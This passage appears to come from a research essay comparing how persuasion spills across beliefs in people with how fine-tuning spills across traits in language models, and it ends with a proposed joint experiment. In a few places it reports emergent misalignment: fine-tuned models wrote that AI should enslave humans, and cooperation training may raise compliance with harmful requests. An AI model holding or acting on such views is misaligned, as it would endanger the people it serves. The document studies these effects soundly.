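Coppock and Green scored every answer so that a higher number meant a more libertarian opinion, then averaged the changes with their signs, so a rise on one issue could cancel a fall on another. Hunter and colleagues dropped the signs and averaged the sizes. Suppose an intervention moves its target by 1 and four other traits by +0.3, −0.3, +0.2 and −0.2:

signed spillover = (0.3 − 0.3 + 0.2 − 0.2) ÷ 4 = 0

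absolute spillover = (0.3 + 0.3 + 0.2 + 0.2) ÷ 4 = 0.25

The same data give a spillover of either 0 or 25 percent.

A signed average can miss real changes in opposite directions. An absolute average catches them, but it also counts random error, because errors of +0.1 and −0.1 no longer cancel. This error would add a lot to the human results. Two of Coppock and Green's samples also had a fifth article, on climate change. If the groups were equal in size, each had roughly 420 to 500 people. With groups that small, chance alone makes readers and non-readers differ on a typical question by about 0.05 standard deviations. Dividing that by the target effects gives an absolute spillover of 12 percent on Mechanical Turk, 22 percent on Lucid and 25 percent in the elite sample, even if no article changed anyone's mind about another issue. The gap between −1.7 and 27 percent is therefore mostly uninformative.

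This doesn't mean that models and people are alike. When Graham and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on slanted economics, its views on other topics moved about 70 percent as far as its views on economics. That figure is signed, meaning it takes account of direction as well as size. For character traits, a signed measure needs a theory of which direction counts as positive. Hunter and colleagues provide something close to this for the pairs of traits with the largest human forecasts. Among those pairs, spillover rose by about 0.45 for every 1 that the forecast rose. Some of that rise may be drift, but random error would not produce it.

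Signed averages can also hide opposite changes among people. Keskintürk, Bello and Vaisey (2026), in *The promises and pitfalls of using panel data*, break an average change into three parts:

average change = share of people who changed × average size of their change × net direction

Net direction is the share of changers who moved up minus the share who moved down. An average rise of 0.1 could mean that everyone rose by 0.1 (1 × 0.1 × 1), or that half the people moved by a full point, 60 percent of them up and 40 percent down (0.5 × 1 × 0.2). Keskintürk and colleagues found that repeated surveys can narrow down the possibilities but rarely show which individuals changed, because survey answers contain too much error. Such error is less of a problem with models, since researchers can ask the same model the same question hundreds of times before and after an intervention.

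### Different units

Both teams report effects in standard deviations, but these measure different things. For people, the standard deviation measures how much answers vary from person to person. Someone who moves up from the middle by half a standard deviation overtakes about a fifth of the population. For the models, it measures how much scores vary across test questions and across all the modified versions of the model. Since that variation is not between people, it is hard to judge from a model's shift of half a standard deviation whether the change is large by human standards.

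Dividing the spillover by the target effect doesn't solve this, because the result still depends on the scale. Suppose training raises a model's score on the target trait from 50 to 80 out of 100, and its score on another trait from 95 to 99. On the plain scale, the spillover is 4 ÷ 30, or 13 percent of the target effect. Hunter and colleagues use a log-odds scale, which stretches differences near the ends. On that scale, the spillover is 98 percent of the target effect before they divide by the standard deviations. Both scales are defensible, but chat models score near the end of the scale on many good traits, so the choice can change which traits seem to have moved most. Most of the human studies use plain scales.

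### A short article and a change to the weights

The opinion article about Wall Street is about 300 words long, and people read it once, whether or not it has an effect. Fine-tuning changes the weights that produce every answer. When Hunter and colleagues trained by reward, they continued until the model's average score for the target trait reached 85 percent of the maximum or they had completed 15 rounds. They also left out runs in which the target trait barely moved.

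Whether this makes the percentages misleading depends on how change spreads between beliefs. In the belief network model, the strength of a push doesn't affect the share of the change that spreads. Doubling the push from the railway article would move the belief about railways by 0.96 instead of 0.76, and the belief about government by 0.45 instead of 0.35. In both cases, the belief about government moves 46 percent as far as the belief about railways. The share stays the same because a stronger article persuades more people about railways but doesn't change what people who hold that belief tend to think about government.

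Keskintürk's model implies the opposite. In the earlier example, where looking for inconsistencies took an effort of 0.2, a gap of 0.3 between two beliefs was too small to change the second. A stronger article that opened a gap of 0.5 would change it, because 0.5² is 0.25, which is more than 0.2. If people work like this, a weak article could cause no spillover even though a strong one would cause a lot. Coppock and Green also expect larger target effects to be more likely to spread. This makes strength the most serious obstacle to comparing their results with fine-tuning.

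A religious conversion or several years in another country would be a closer human match, because both involve long, repeated exposure and can have lasting effects. But researchers can't randomly assign people to convert, and a convert also gets new friends, reading and obligations, any of which could change other beliefs directly. Coppock and Green raise the same objection to studies of perestroika (the Soviet reforms of the 1980s), the September 11 attacks and the American tax revolt of the late 1970s, calling such events "compound treatments". Only the perestroika study both addressed dynamic constraint directly and followed the same people over time.

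In the closest experiment, Broockman and Kalla paid conservative viewers of Fox News to watch CNN for a month. *Political and Nonpolitical Belief Change Elicits Behavioral Change* (Vlasceanu, McMahon and colleagues, 2023) reports that the viewers' political beliefs changed. But a month of CNN covers dozens of issues, so the experiment can't show that a change on one issue spread to another. Fine-tuning has a similar flaw, since example answers also teach more than one thing. This kind of immersion is therefore a reasonable match for fine-tuning when studying how broadly someone changes, but not when studying what caused each change.

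Giving models a weaker push would be easier. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) describes prompts that push models to seven levels of a trait, from −3 to +3, and measures how closely their behaviour follows. Researchers could use similar prompts to find the level that moves a model about as far as an article moves a reader. There is some evidence that a weak push can have wide effects in models. Putting five left-leaning economics answers in GPT-4.1's prompt moved its views on other topics almost as far as its views on economics, although five right-leaning answers did not.

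### Populations and individuals

A correlation across people can differ from the relation within each person, even in sign. For example, practised typists are faster and make fewer errors than beginners, but each typist makes more errors when they speed up.

This happens with political beliefs too. *Between-person methods provide limited insight about within-person belief systems* (Brandt and Morgan, 2021) used Dutch and American surveys that followed people for between six months and ten years. Correlations between beliefs across people were larger than correlations between changes in beliefs within a person, and some had the opposite sign. A survey taken at a single moment mostly reflected differences between people. In an interview with Grossmann, Brandt said that such correlations show how society is divided, not necessarily how beliefs connect in anyone's mind.

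Another example comes from personality research. PsyPost, a psychology news site, describes a study by Osborne and colleagues that followed more than 17,000 New Zealanders. Conservatives were less open to new experiences on average, but changes in a person's openness did not predict later changes in their conservatism, or vice versa.

Cassario and Brandt built a separate network of political attitudes for each person. In one participant's network, attitudes to the Democratic Party were strongly linked to many issues, and in another's, attitudes to equality were. About a third of participants had something other than a party at the centre of their network, which an average across the sample would hide. These networks show the links people report, which come partly from watching politics. They did not test whether changing one attitude changes the attitudes linked to it.

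Other methods rely less on rating long lists of pairs. *Visual Network tool* describes software that maps a person's beliefs from an open-ended conversation. In *Assessing complex belief structures with the triads task*, 56 people judged which two of three concepts were most alike. Their scores two weeks later correlated with their first scores at 0.78 on average, so this kind of map is fairly stable.

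A language model has no obvious population, and the researchers in this field have used several substitutes.

| Stand-in for a population | What a correlation between two traits then describes |
|---|---|
| Modified versions of one model | How the traits change together when researchers intervene |
| Different models | How the traits differ between developers' products |
| One model playing many roles | Which traits the model gives to the same characters |

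Hunter and colleagues used between 73 and 89 modified versions of each original model. Differences among versions of one model are closer to changes within one person than to differences between people. But they compared the results with human trait correlations, which describe differences between people. The correlation of 0.32 between the spillover forecast from human data and the spillover observed in the models therefore doesn't show that models differ from people. Correlations between people might predict spillover within a person just as badly, and nobody has calculated the equivalent figure for the same 24 traits in humans.

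This is a serious obstacle to any claim that models have, or lack, a human-like structure of traits. The choice of population can also change the structure. Hunter and colleagues found three clusters of traits across all the modified versions, but when they used only the versions fine-tuned to raise a trait, 14 to 18 per model, the data supported only one or two. The problem is smaller for individual side effects. If training a model to cooperate makes it comply with more harmful requests than matched neutral training does, developers need to know that, whatever the right population is.

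### Stated values and conduct

Almost all the human experiments measure what people say on a survey. Vlasceanu and colleagues tested whether changing beliefs also changes choices, in two experiments with 576 people in total.

In the first, 183 people rated the accuracy of 16 statements about health, for example that a child's untreated wandering eye can lead to permanent loss of vision. They also divided $100 of the researchers' money among 16 campaigns, each meant to raise awareness of one statement. They then read which statements the evidence supported, rated the statements again and divided the money again. People tended to give more to campaigns whose statements they now found more believable. Vlasceanu and colleagues estimate that 34 percent of the evidence's effect on donations came through changed beliefs (interval 17 to 50 percent). That estimate is uncertain because the researchers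 did not randomly assign people's beliefs or the changes in them.

In the second experiment, 393 people rated eight political statements and chose how much of $10 to donate and how much to keep. Donations again followed changes in belief, but in a further analysis the researchers found this only among Democrats, and only on topics that Democrats tend to favour. They call this analysis exploratory and say that it needs repeating. They also cite studies in which correcting false statements by Donald Trump changed people's belief in the statements but not their intention to vote for him.

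Even the clearer results provide little evidence about conduct in general. People have no reason to pay to publicise a claim they have just learned is false, so these donations come close to restating a belief. In the first experiment, the donations also cost participants nothing. A test of conduct should use a choice that the message doesn't mention.

The line between words and conduct is different for a chatbot than for a person, because writing an answer can itself be the harmful act, as when a model gives someone dangerous medical advice. A model's rating of how much it values power, however, is only a statement about itself. What a model says can also differ from what it does. For example, Betley and colleagues' models wrote that AI should enslave humans, but they usually still refused openly harmful requests.

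There is some evidence that models' self-descriptions match their behaviour. Hunter and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff in which models with emergent misalignment were aware of being misaligned. But models seem worse at predicting how training would change them. When Hunter and colleagues asked three models to predict which direction fine-tuning would move their own traits, the models were right 60 percent of the time. Claude Opus 5.5, predicting changes in other models, was right 64 percent of the time. Researchers can therefore use a questionnaire to compare how people and models describe their values, but they need a separate test to draw conclusions about how either behaves.

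### Judges and test questions

People usually rate themselves, whereas a language model rated all the answers in Hunter and colleagues' experiments. When the researchers had another model rescore 1,200 answers, the correlation between the two sets of scores was 0.92 overall and ranged from 0.69 to 0.95 for individual traits. Human raters made only spot checks. Two models can agree because they share a mistaken assumption, such as that a warm answer is also an honest one. If these two did, the tested model's traits could seem to go together as people expect even when its behaviour doesn't fit that pattern.

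The choice of test questions has the opposite effect, making people and models look less alike. Hunter and colleagues removed questions that brought out several traits at once, but human questionnaires often contain such overlaps. For example, according to the notes given to Claude, narcissism and the need for power overlap as concepts, which raises the correlation between them in people. The size of each bias is unknown, but both are easier to remove than the difference in strength, because people and models can answer the same questions.

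### One experiment for people and models

A fair test could begin with five new articles of about 500 words each. One would argue that personal achievement deserves more weight in life, and another that it deserves less. Two more would argue for and against tradition, and the fifth would cover a neutral topic, such as how glass is made. The articles have to be new because models have probably seen Coppock and Green's in training.

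People would first rate all ten of Schwartz's values on separate scales, so that a rise in one doesn't force another down. They would also say which values they think go together, as in Cassario and Brandt's studies. A week later, each person would read one randomly chosen article and rate the values again. They would take a final survey two weeks later. The models would get one of these articles in their prompt and answer the same questions many times. To test the role of strength, researchers would also fine-tune fresh copies of each model on similar arguments, stopping once achievement or tradition had moved as far as it did in people.

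To measure behavior, the study would ask people and models to choose which of two prewritten replies to send to someone seeking advice, for example on whether to take a promotion or spend more time with a sick parent. They would also divide a real donation among charities not mentioned in the articles. Both tasks have fixed options, so no judge has to score the responses.

The researchers would take half the difference between the changes after two opposing articles, as with the models trained on left- and right-leaning text. This removes any change that both articles cause. For both people and models, they would divide the result by the standard deviation of people's answers in the first survey. They would report the signed and absolute averages, along with the absolute average expected by chance.

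The human part could use fewer people than either of Turner-Zwinkels and Brandt's main experiments. If each article moves its target by 0.3 standard deviations and a fifth of that spreads to a related value, the related value would rise by 0.06 after one article and fall by 0.06 after its opposite, a difference of 0.12. If people's ratings in the first two surveys correlate at 0.8, about 400 people per article, or 2,000 in all, would give an 80 percent chance of detecting that difference.

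The researchers would then correlate each model's pattern of spillover with the human pattern. They would also split the human sample in half at random and correlate the halves with each other, to show how close a match they could expect. If a model's pattern matches the human one about as closely as the halves match each other, the model's values shift as people's do. If the halves don't match, the experiment has found no human pattern to compare the models with.
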